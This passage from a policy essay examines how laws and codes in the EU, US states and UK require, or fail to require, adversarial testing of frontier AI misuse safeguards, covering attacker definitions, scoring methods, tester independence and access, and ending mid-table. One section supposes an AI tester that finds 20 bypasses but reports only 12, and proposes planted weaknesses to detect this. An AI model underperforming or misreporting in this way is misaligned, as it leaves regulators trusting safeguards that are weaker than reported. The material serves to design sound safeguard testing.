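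Illinois's requirements may matter well beyond the state. Dougherty (2026) cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the laws' shared template has effectively become a national standard, whereas Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. On testing, "national standard" is the better description, because all three laws let the developer choose the test. A developer can also satisfy the Illinois act by complying with a federal standard that the state has approved, but only if that standard requires third-party audits at least as strict as the act's.

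### The federal framework tests hacking ability

No such federal standard exists yet. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release, and the White House completed it in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that companies can decline to take part.

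These tests measure capability, so a high score would be a useful warning before release but would not show how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which share one model, would get the same score for maximum hacking ability even though their safeguards differ.

Neither the federal framework nor the state laws require anyone to test whether a company's safeguards work. Under the federal framework, outsiders may test what a model can do, but only if the company agrees. The state laws require the company only to explain how it protects the public.

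### The dispute over mandatory testing

The most detailed recent case for changing this comes from the UK, which has no legislation on frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. That cooperation does not guarantee that the institute can access models before release, or that anyone will act when it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

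The committee listed ten gaps in UK rules, several of which correspond to decisions that a testing requirement has to settle. The UK has no definition of acceptable harm, no statutory power to get access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no duty to produce safety evidence before release, and no power to stop a deployment. None of the ten headings concerns the attacker that a safeguard has to withstand, so a law could close every gap and still let the provider choose a weak attacker for its tests.

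The committee also gave two economic reasons: it expects AI to bring large benefits only if people trust it, and it thinks the UK could export AI testing and assurance services. But it acknowledged that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British testing law would therefore need some way to bind foreign companies, such as a condition on selling in the UK. A company could respond by releasing its models there late or not at all. By convention, the government has two months to reply to the report, until mid-January 2027.

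Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the most prominent advocates in the United States of mandatory testing, which his own company would have to undergo. In June 2026, he argued that Trump's order should go further and called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The proposal would cover companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop, or at least discourage, the release of models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. The company also warned against overly broad regulatory power and wanted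 procedural and judicial limits on the agency that would write the detailed rules.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place "and how they test them". His plan included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training.

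*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the plan's reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. Mandatory testing could serve large companies' interests because they can absorb the cost of red teams and auditors more easily than new competitors can. A company that helps to write the test can also favour the kind of safeguard it already has. Strict rules on attacks could weigh most heavily on developers who publish their models' files, since they cannot rely on filters or account bans.

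Some people who want AI regulated have related concerns about the industry's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

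Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most small companies, which answers part of the charge, but they would still cover a well-funded newcomer that spends heavily on research and has little revenue. Mandatory testing is also hard to dismiss as merely a commercial strategy, because the British committee, which has no AI product to sell, reached several of the same conclusions as Amodei.

Companies can also gain from weak rules. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how New York's governor proposed to replace her state's bill with nearly the same wording as California's law, which legislators had already changed significantly at the request of AI developers. New York's legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. Under the resulting laws, developers choose their own tests and decide what counts as passing. The worry about capture is therefore a better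 reason to have someone other than the developers set the terms of a mandatory test than to have no mandatory test.

A mandatory test could also have little force. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a proposed American framework that would require models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

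### Who has to describe, attack and define

The three American state laws and the European Code all require providers to describe their safeguards. Only the Code states that the safeguards themselves must be tested adversarially, and a company can decline to sign it. Article 55(1) is binding and requires adversarial testing, but a provider can dispute whether that includes testing the safeguards. None of the five texts defines the attacker who wants to misuse a model.

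This last gap weakens even the European rules. The provider gets to choose the attacker, and the tests by Kurakin and colleagues showed that results depend heavily on the attacker. After the test, the regulator has to argue about what counts as "state-of-the-art" or "sufficiently robust".

| | EU AI Act, Article 55(1) | EU Code | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
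| Force and dates | Binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Binding; from 1 January 2026 (California) and 1 January 2027 (New York) | Binding; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Must the provider describe its safeguards? | It must document its adversarial testing | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, publicly | Yes, publicly |
| Must anyone attack them? | Someone must attack the model; safeguards not mentioned | Yes | Only if the provider's own framework promises it | Only if the provider's own framework promises it |
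| Claim under test | Left open | Safeguards are "sufficiently robust" | Provider chooses | Provider chooses |
| Attacker | Undefined | Misuse actors relevant to the risk, as the provider identifies them | Undefined | Undefined |
| Testers | Left open | Provider's team and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Provider chooses | Provider chooses; an independent auditor checks compliance |
| Passing result | Left open | Provider's own criteria, with a safety margin | Provider chooses | Provider chooses |
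| Method | State of the art | State of the art; depth depends on reliance on the safeguard | Provider chooses | Provider chooses |
| After the test | Provider must mitigate systemic risks | No release unless the provider finds the risk acceptable | Provider publishes a summary | Provider publishes a summary and, each year, a redacted audit report |

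## Defining the claim and an adequate adversary

A provider that can choose its own attacker can nearly always pass its own test. To prevent that, a rule has to specify a claim that a test could prove false and describe the attacker who will try to disprove it. In the invented case, the claim is that a non-expert with public access, 200 hours and €10,000 cannot get repeatable help across 50 test tasks. A provider and a regulator could still disagree about what almost every word of that claim means, so the drafter should define the terms before the test starts.

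### Writing a claim that can fail

"Help with a biological weapon" is too broad to score, so the test uses 50 narrower tasks instead. The helpful-only version of the model should be able to do each task, because otherwise a failed attack reveals nothing about the safeguard. Each task should also be one that a non-expert could not easily do with a search engine, because otherwise a successful attack adds little danger. Biologists would have to choose the tasks and hide them from the engineers who tune the filters, because the engineers could otherwise block those 50 tasks and little else.

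The tasks should also cover partial steps, because a provider could truthfully claim that its model never gives a complete recipe for a weapon even if users collected the recipe in parts over twenty conversations.

The AI Security Institute breaks total cyber risk into separate models, each with a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. A provider can divide the claims about its safeguards in the same way. A trained biologist would need less help than a novice, and different help, so a result for novices doesn't test the claim about biologists.

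The claim also has to name the version of the model, the filters, the monitoring settings and the product they run in. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which governs security certification of digital products, requires a certificate to state whether it covers the whole product or only parts. The company must also keep what it sells "strictly identical" to what the evaluators examined. A provider that retrains its filters every day could not meet that condition, so a rule for AI would have to list the changes that invalidate an earlier test result.

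The attack budget should count attempts as well as hours. In two hundred hours, or five working weeks, a person who tries something every two minutes would make 6,000 attempts, and an attack program could make far more. The €10,000 could pay for extra accounts, computing power or subscriptions to other AI models. It could also pay a skilled person to carry out the attack, in which case the "non-expert" would only be paying for it. The drafter has to specify whether that is allowed.

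"Repeatable" should mean that the same method works again from a fresh account. That excludes a single lucky answer but includes a method that someone could post online for others to follow. "Across 50 tasks" could mean any of them, most of them or all of them. A method that works on 5 tasks is much less worrying than one that works on 45, so the claim must specify how many before anyone can test it.

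The 200 hours could come from a model of how far the effort needed to defeat safeguards deters real-world misuse. The AI Security Institute describes how a developer could put its red team's estimate of that effort into such a model. A regulator could work backwards through the same model, from the risk it will accept to the effort that defeating the safeguards must take. The answer would depend heavily on guesses about how persistent would-be misusers are, because there is little evidence. But a provider that picks a number without a model is also guessing, and nobody can see the assumptions behind the guess.

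### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The most developed public guide to this work is the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. It proposes a five-principle plan for assessing safeguards and includes a template of questions for developers to answer.

The developer starts by stating what its safeguards have to achieve. The AI Security Institute suggests doing this by rewriting existing policies. For example, "Users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes "Safeguards must prevent users from being able to" do so. The new version sets a requirement for the safeguards rather than a rule for users, so a test of the model can show that it has not been met. The institute also considers it valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions. In the invented case, one assumption might be that a banned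 user cannot easily open another account.

Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. The institute divides these into safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, safeguards that keep a user out of the system, and safeguards that keep the others working over time. The provider's refusal training and filters belong to the first group and its account bans to the second. It has listed nothing in the third, and writing the plan would reveal that gap before an attacker found it. The guide does not cover protection against theft of the model.

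The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough. This evidence can come from red-teaming the safeguards together or one at a time, from static tests on existing datasets, or from automated attacks. The institute considers it important that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. A developer could still put most of its effort into static tests, so a regulator that adopted this step should say which kinds of evidence it will accept for which claims.

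In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that previously tested well. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute sees value in having outsiders critique this justification and in publishing a version without sensitive details.

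The order of the steps is useful because a developer that writes down the requirement before seeing the results can't quietly narrow the claim to fit them. But the institute wrote the guide for developers who want to do this well. The developer both sets the requirement and judges the evidence, so it could set a weak requirement, follow all five steps, and learn only that it had met that requirement. A law could keep the same steps but set the requirement itself by fixing the threat actor and the budget.

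### Describing the attacker

An adequate description covers six properties. For the invented case, a drafter might fill them in like this:

| Property | The attacker in the invented case | How a vague rule could weaken the test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | No training in biology after school; no professional experience of attacking AI systems | The provider uses testers who have neither the skill nor any wish to learn |
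| Knowledge of the safeguard | Everything published, including other people's bypasses | The provider forbids testers to look anything up |
| Access | The public website, through ordinary accounts | Testers get one account, and a ban ends the test |
| Tools | Any software or AI model that the public can obtain | Testers type every message by hand |
| Attack budget | 200 hours, €10,000 and a stated number of attempts | Testers stop after an afternoon |
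| Freedom to adapt | May change approach at any time in response to refusals and bans | Testers work through a script |

The attacker's skill needs two entries, one for subject knowledge and one for getting round safeguards. A virologist may be bad at getting round a filter, while a teenager who is good at jailbreaks may not recognise a useful answer about viruses. If the rule specifies only "a non-expert", the provider can choose testers who lack both skills, even though the attacker it should worry about may have one of them. The attacker in the table lacks both but can read published bypasses, which makes up for some of the missing skill.

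The adversary's tools are now the part of its definition most likely to go out of date. A non-expert in 2026 can ask an AI model to plan and run the attack, and the tests by Kurakin and colleagues showed how much the outcome depends on which model is used. If the rule allows "any AI model that the public can obtain", the adversary grows stronger whenever someone releases a better model, without any change to the rule. This would be less predictable for the provider than a named tool, but it would keep the test closer to the real threat, because real attackers can use the new model too.

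A rule can easily give testers the freedom to adapt their attacks, and this freedom matters most given the experiments on fixed attacks. Testers should also be free to adapt when they attack account monitoring. A real attacker whose account is suspended will open another one and behave more carefully, so a test that has to stop at the first ban will make the monitoring look more effective than it is.

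### Whether the Code's duty to match misuse actors covers safeguards

Among current rules, Appendix 3.2 of the European Code comes closest to prescribing the attacker that tests must represent. It requires signatories to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to each risk scenario. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. If the relevant misuse actor could retrain the model, the evaluators must be able to retrain it too.

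Whether this duty applies to tests of safeguards is debatable. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities and other properties so that evaluators can measure their full range, which seems to describe a capability test. The Code also calls for providers to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the "fully elicited" model, which suggests that elicitation applies to the model without safeguards. Appendix 3.3, which covers safeguards, sets a separate standard, "state-of-the-art techniques", and does not mention misuse actors. A provider could therefore conclude that it must match real attackers when it measures the model's capabilities, but not when it tests the safeguards.

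The opposite reading, that Appendix 3.2 applies to tests of safeguards too, is stronger. That appendix covers "the model evaluations" without exception, and Appendix 3.3 describes the assessment of safeguards as part of those evaluations. The techniques also overlap, since the Code lists fine-tuning and prompt engineering as ways to elicit abilities, and attackers use much the same methods against safeguards. The signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. An evaluator who matched attackers' skill when testing the unprotected model but not when testing its filters would defeat that purpose.

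Even on this reading, the duty depends on the provider's own risk scenarios. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, but does not require them to give the attacker's hours, money or skill. It lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the possible sources of risk, so the AI Office would have a basis for asking about them. The office could settle both questions with short guidance stating that Appendix 3.2 applies to safeguard tests and that each misuse scenario must state the six properties.

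### Levels of attacker

Other fields already write attackers into their rules. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale of five "operational capacity" levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. A later study by RAND on protecting AI companies' research secrets reprints the definitions:

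| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have sensitive access |
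| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access and infrastructure that a state has built over decades |

The headcounts and budgets are upper limits. The Code's profile of an outside thief is evidently based on this scale, because it is almost identical to OC3, with the budget in a different currency.

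A label like "OC3" is attractive for a rule because it is short and providers, testers and regulators can all use it to mean roughly the same thing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) called for red-teaming specifications calibrated to each level from OC3 to OC5. A specification would fix, for example, how large and expert the team must be, how long it works, how much internal code it sees at the start and what kinds of attack it may use. The experts consulted for the paper ranked this the second most cost-effective of the priorities they considered.

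According to Gekker and colleagues, companies can hire red teams that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but no commercial service can fully imitate OC5. They propose giving the team a head start, such as an insider's password, detailed knowledge of the system or the network access an unknown software flaw would provide. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI laboratories and governments, and the paper discloses that the company could profit if others adopted the recommendations. RAND asked its independent reviewers to check whether this interest had influenced the paper. The proposal may still be sound, but a regulator should get estimates of the necessary team size from someone who doesn't sell red-teaming.

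For misuse safeguards, the bigger problem is that RAND built the scale for theft. The 2024 study did not cover misuse through a product's ordinary interface, and Gekker and colleagues are also mainly concerned with stolen weights and sabotage. The attacker in the invented case has the time and money of OC2 but less skill than OC1, and the scale does not account for knowledge of biology. RAND acknowledges that combining several properties into one scale is a simplification, and advises readers to pick the level that fits best and adapt it. A company planning its own defences can do that, but putting "adapt as necessary" in a legal requirement would let the provider choose the attacker.

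Theft and misuse also differ in the number of attackers. RAND estimates what each level can do in a single operation, and warns that at least one success is more likely when many operations are likely. Very few groups can mount an OC5 operation. A public chat model may have millions of users, so even a tiny proportion of determined ones could be a large group. A safeguard that would probably stop each of them could still fail against one.

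### Scoring the attack

Under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards, evaluators look for weaknesses and estimate how much time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need to exploit each one. They assign points to each factor, and the total is the "attack potential" that the attack requires.

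Suppose that a tester in the invented case finds a bypass that uses up the whole 200 hours. With the standard's general points table, the score would be:

| Factor | What the bypass requires | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five weeks, in the band from one to two months | 7 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access, with no risk of detection | 0 |
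| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

A total of 0 to 9 means that an attacker with "Basic" potential could carry out the attack. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19) and High (20 to 24). At the second of the standard's five levels of vulnerability testing, a product fails if an attacker below Enhanced-Basic can exploit a weakness, so the provider's safeguards would fail at that level.

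The provider might object that its account monitoring makes long attacks risky. The table gives 10 points for opportunity when an attacker needs access for a month or more and could be detected, which would raise the total to 17, or Moderate. The safeguard would then pass the third level as well as the second, despite the same bypass by the same layman, and the EU's certification scheme counts the third level as "high" assurance. The ten extra points assume that the monitoring would detect the attack. Before a regulator accepts them, testers should attack through ordinary accounts and see whether anyone stops them.

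Publication, by contrast, lowers the score. The bypass took five weeks to find, but someone who reads about it online might copy it in an hour, which would reduce the 7 points for time to 0. Common Criteria recognises that public information about weaknesses can substantially strengthen an attacker. Any user of a hosted AI model can use a published bypass, so the lower score is more realistic from the day of publication.

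A rule for AI safeguards could copy two features of this method. Evaluators who find an attack beyond the required level must report it as a "residual" weakness, though it doesn't make the product fail. They must also report their estimate for each factor, so a regulator who disagrees with the total can trace the disagreement to a specific estimate.

The points wouldn't transfer well to AI safeguards. They suit an attacker who works on a device in a laboratory, and they don't account for the number of attempts or help from an AI model. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the scoring to one type of hardware, and smartcards have their own version. The European Commission has updated these documents as technology and threats have changed. The EU scheme normally requires a product-specific method like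 these for its two most demanding levels. Somebody would have to write one for AI safeguards, and it would go out of date faster than the one for smartcards.

### Building the attacker from current intelligence

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, takes a third approach for banks. Financial authorities decide which institutions are important enough to need "threat-led" penetration testing, and those institutions must normally do it at least every three years. The test must imitate the tactics of real attackers who threaten the institution being tested, but the act doesn't set the attacker's budget or skill.

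An outside intelligence provider first studies who might attack the bank and how. The bank then selects at least three scenarios, with input from the authority's test managers. A red team carries them out against the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, while the staff who defend those systems don't know about the test. If the team gets stuck, the few people at the bank who do know can give it a "leg-up", such as a password, so that the later defences also get tested. This serves the same purpose as the head start that Gekker and colleagues suggest.

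For the provider in the invented case, an equivalent test would start with evidence about the people who try to misuse chat models: which accounts the provider has banned, what methods circulate on public forums and what the police have seen. Red-teamers would then use ordinary accounts on the live website, without telling the team that reviews suspicious users. This would test account monitoring properly, which a test on an isolated copy of the model can't do.

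The weakness of this approach is its reliance on threat intelligence. Banks are attacked constantly, and investigators have years of records about the groups responsible. There are far fewer known attempts to build a biological weapon with an AI model, and much of the evidence about attempted misuse is in the provider's own logs, so an outside intelligence firm would depend on the company whose safeguards it was helping to test. DORA's detailed rules partly address this by allowing one of the selected scenarios to describe a threat that nobody has yet seen. For biological misuse, a regulator would probably need that exception most of the time.

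Combining the three approaches is easier than choosing between them. A legal text could list the six properties separately, as Common Criteria lists its five factors, and require a minimum for each. Guidance could set these minimums, and the regulator could revise it using current intelligence, which bank testers also use under DORA. A single level like OC2 is best kept for protection against theft.

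### Testing with a stronger attacker than expected

There is a good argument for testing a claim about non-experts with stronger testers. The AI policy think tank IAPS (2024) urged the American standards agency NIST to recommend realistic simulation of "well-resourced, persistent, and highly motivated adversaries" as good practice for finding catastrophic misuse risks. A test involves a few people for a few weeks, while the public has far more people and time. Attack tools will also improve after the test ends. If experts with every advantage fail to get past the safeguards, a novice is unlikely to succeed, so one demanding test can support several weaker claims. An expert's bypass can also reach novices within hours if the expert publishes it.

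There are also substantial arguments against using expert testers as the standard. Experts have eventually broken nearly every safeguard they have seriously attacked. If the rule counts any expert success as a failure, the result won't help a regulator tell good safeguards from bad ones. A provider under pressure to pass could also make its filters so strict that they block medical students. Bayoumi and colleagues found that layered defences already increase wrongful refusals considerably. In biology, an expert tester such as a virologist can fill the gaps in a vague answer and score it as useful when a novice could not have used it.

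Most of this disagreement disappears if the rule distinguishes the testers who search for bypasses from the attacker described in the claim. Skilled testers should do the searching, because they will find more. For each bypass, they should record the hours, attempts, money and any specialist knowledge it took. The provider fails if the attacker in the claim could have done the same within the budget. Otherwise the bypass goes into the report as a residual weakness, as it would under Common Criteria.

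Evaluators can test whether a non-expert "could have done the same". In the invented case, they could write down an expert's bypass as somebody might post it online, and ask several people without training to use it on the 50 tasks in a controlled setting. If these people get the same help as the expert, the bypass defeats the claim as soon as it becomes public, however skilled its inventor was. Even if the expert would never have published it, other experts can find it too, and the provider has no control over what they do.

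There should also be a limit on how much stronger the assumed attacker is. Testing a chat filter against a thousand people with a state's resources would be very expensive, and such an attacker probably wouldn't need the chat model. The extra strength should be based on something specific, such as the attack tools likely to be public by the date of the next test.

### When anyone can download the model

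The claim in the invented case depends on the provider keeping its model on its own computers. If the provider publishes the weights, "public access" includes access to the whole model, and anyone can run it without the filters, account bans or limits on attempts. Retraining can also remove the model's refusals. Gekker and colleagues note that research has shown this takes relatively few training examples and preserves the model's full abilities.

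Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that could still work after an attacker downloads the model, because the attacker has to restore the missing knowledge. For example, a company might remove material on cyberattacks and find that its model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%.

The removal would have doubled the model's failure rate on the test, but the model would still pass most of it. Much of the remaining score would probably come from general programming skill, which no company could remove without ruining the product.

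The score also measures only what the model can do as the company trained it, but an attacker who finds the missing material can train the model on it. A regulator mainly needs to know how hard that would be. Recovering the lost ten points might take a weekend and a few hundred euros, or it might take a specialist team. The safeguard would be much weaker in the first case, but the scores are consistent with both.

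A claim about a downloadable model needs to specify an attacker's retraining budget. A drafter could require evidence that an attacker who spends up to €10,000 on computing and uses any public data cannot raise the model's score on the dangerous tasks above a stated level. Testers would have to do that retraining in a secure setting and measure the result. They would also have to try several methods, because a clumsy attempt would make the safeguard look stronger than it is. The testing would have to finish before release because, although a provider can repair a hosted model after a failed test, it can't recall downloaded copies.

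A provider that hosts its model would need to add the same budget to its claim before selling retraining as a service.

### When the attacker is an AI model

AI attackers can make thousands of attempts cheaply, and the best now rival human red-teamers. However, they may not attack as well as they can. An evaluator can easily spot an outright refusal and use another model, but it is harder to notice when a model accepts the work and does it badly.

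Suppose an AI tester is trying to get help with a biological weapon from a provider's model, and it is able to find 20 bypasses in the safeguards. The tester's training has made it less likely to pursue that goal, even in a test, so it drops some attacks that were working and reports only 12 bypasses. The report would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, and its readers couldn't tell that the tester could have found more.

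Evaluators can check how strong the testers are by planting weaknesses for them to find. Someone other than the testers copies the system, deliberately weakens the copy's safeguards in a few known ways, and asks the testers to attack it. The share of planted weaknesses that the testers find directly measures their strength. Software engineers have long used a similar method, adding known bugs to a program to see how many its reviewers catch.

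In the invented case, the regulator might have ten weaknesses planted in a copy of the provider's filters. If the testers find eight of them and then fail to break the real system, their failure is fairly good evidence for the claim. If they find only two, their failure is weak evidence, and the regulator should ask for better testers before drawing any conclusion about the filters. The check works equally well for detecting unskilled people, contractors who want to please the provider and AI models that hold back.

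If the tester is an AI model, the evaluators can also vary how they describe the job. They would have the model look for the same planted weaknesses in two sessions with no shared memory, calling the job a safety test in one and routine software work in the other. A clear difference between the two sets of results would suggest that the model can find more than it reports.

The planted weaknesses have to be hard enough to distinguish a strong team from a weak one, but not impossible to find. Old bypasses that the provider has since fixed are good candidates, because the provider may have a record of how long people took to find them. They would need to be altered so that testers couldn't look them up. The copy of the system that contains the planted weaknesses must stay off the public website, and the testers shouldn't know how many weaknesses it contains or which system is the real one.

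A capable model might still recognise a planted weakness as artificial and report it while withholding a real one. Using testers from different sources reduces that danger, because two AI models from different companies and a human team are less likely to all withhold the same bypass. If one of them finds a serious weakness in the real system that the others missed, the regulator learns about the other testers as well as the safeguard.

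## Choosing the testers and giving them access

The provider in the invented case could ask four groups to attack its safeguards: its own staff, a firm it hires, a government institute, or members of the public who compete for prizes. No group is best in every respect.

| Testers | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | Know the safeguards best, but may share the designers' assumptions | None | Dangerous results stay inside the company | Salaries |
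| Hired firm | Varies; good firms have attacked many companies' models | Weaker the more of its income comes from the provider | Depends on contracts and the firm's own security | Fees for scarce specialists |
| Government institute | High at the best institutes | No client to please, but may need the provider's goodwill to get access | Usually strong | Public money, and few staff for many models |
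| Open bounty programme | Unpredictable, occasionally excellent | High | Poor | Prizes, plus staff to check the entries |

The provider's engineers can start early and fix what they find the same day. But their employer loses money if they find something serious the week before a launch, so a rule shouldn't rely on them alone. A hired firm is more independent, though it usually wants the provider to hire it again.

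Government testers can be very good. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique for attacking the best-defended AI systems. It generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. But companies work with AISI voluntarily, so one that disliked the results could stop cooperating.

Bounty programmes get a lot of testing effort for little money, as the public competition that Nasr and colleagues drew on showed. The provider in the invented case would need secrecy, because nobody should publish 50 tasks about biological weapons, and a winning entry might contain a usable answer to one. The provider could admit only vetted researchers. It could also set a harmless stand-in task, such as getting the model to discuss a dye that the filters temporarily block. That would test whether people can get round the filters, but not whether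 the filters recognise dangerous biology.

### Testers and access under the Code

Samwald and colleagues mention bounty programmes only as a way to find security flaws in public-facing software. For model evaluations, which include tests of safeguards, Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. Its examples of suitable qualifications are a PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, and three years' work in a relevant field. The examples don't include a record of breaking safeguards, so a virologist and a benchmark designer could qualify as a team even if neither had ever bypassed one.

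The team must have "adequate access". Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, the raw scores behind its choice of words, and the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. Testers of safeguards use that version as a baseline, giving it the same task and comparing its answer with the one they got past the filters. It is also the most dangerous thing a provider can hand over, since a thief would not need to bypass any safeguards to use it. The Code therefore requires security measures for such access, and outside evaluators need their own security protocols.

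Evaluators should also get information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and past test results. Past results can save a lot of time, because a team that knows which bypasses the provider has fixed can start by looking for variants of them.

The Code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. That period has to cover designing, debugging and running the test, and analysing the results. A team that spends a week preparing and a week writing up has only two weeks to attack the safeguards.

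Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outside evaluators alongside the provider's own team. They must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and they must reach their conclusions free from its control. It is unclear when a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent. Earning 2% of its income from the provider probably wouldn't, but earning 60% probably would. The Code sets no percentage, so the provider judges first and the AI Office can challenge that judgement later.

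A provider may skip outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks by more than an immaterial amount, and the provider must know of no difference, including in the safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. These conditions are a weak test for safeguards, because a provider may not know about a flaw in a new filter until somebody attacks it.

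The Code also makes an exception for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still appoints nobody, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Good evaluators are scarce, so some exception is probably necessary. But a provider could make its own search fail by offering low fees or unattractive terms. The AI Office could make this harder by publishing a list of evaluators that a provider must approach before using the exception.

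Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs, or the model's outputs, without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise a provider could watch an attack develop and block the exact phrases it used before the test ended. But account monitoring works by storing and analysing what users type, so evaluators who refuse permission can't test it. In the invented case, the evaluators should let the monitoring system process their messages but prevent the engineers who tune the filters from reading them.

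### Tests that the Commission runs itself

Under the Code, the provider runs or commissions the tests and uses the results to decide whether to release the model. The European Commission can also test a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how it does so.

Under Article 2, the Commission's request for access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The access can include everything that the provider's own employees have, and more. The provider must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the test, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed. Adaptive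 attacks may need hundreds of attempts, so if the provider allowed only ten an hour, they would fail because of the limit and not because the safeguards worked.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test, which keeps the provider from seeing which weakness the testers are probing. The words "to the extent necessary" allow the Commission to keep logging on for the part of a test that covers account monitoring.

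Article 3 covers the independence of outside experts the Commission appoints. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider under test, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

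The Commission has to weigh these contracts, but they do not automatically disqualify the expert. The field has so few specialists that, under an automatic ban, a provider could make all the best firms unavailable to the Commission for a year by hiring them for its tests under the Code, whether or not it meant to. However, weighing each case allows a provider under investigation to argue about every appointment. It may submit reasoned objections, but an objection can lead to an expert's removal only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

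Under Article 4, the Commission finds experts through an open call. It can keep a standing list of them and appoint from it without a new selection procedure, which would save weeks when a new way to bypass safeguards is spreading. It can also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly or use an ordinary EU procurement procedure.

The Commission's tests are stronger in principle, because the provider neither chooses the testers nor controls their access. But the Commission is unlikely to have enough experts to test every major release, so routine evidence will probably still come from tests that providers arrange.

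### What access providers have allowed

Before the Commission had these powers, outside testers got whatever access companies chose to give. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight companies' practices with the Code's appendices. Much of its information came from the companies' own survey answers.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access before release | Can testers publish? |
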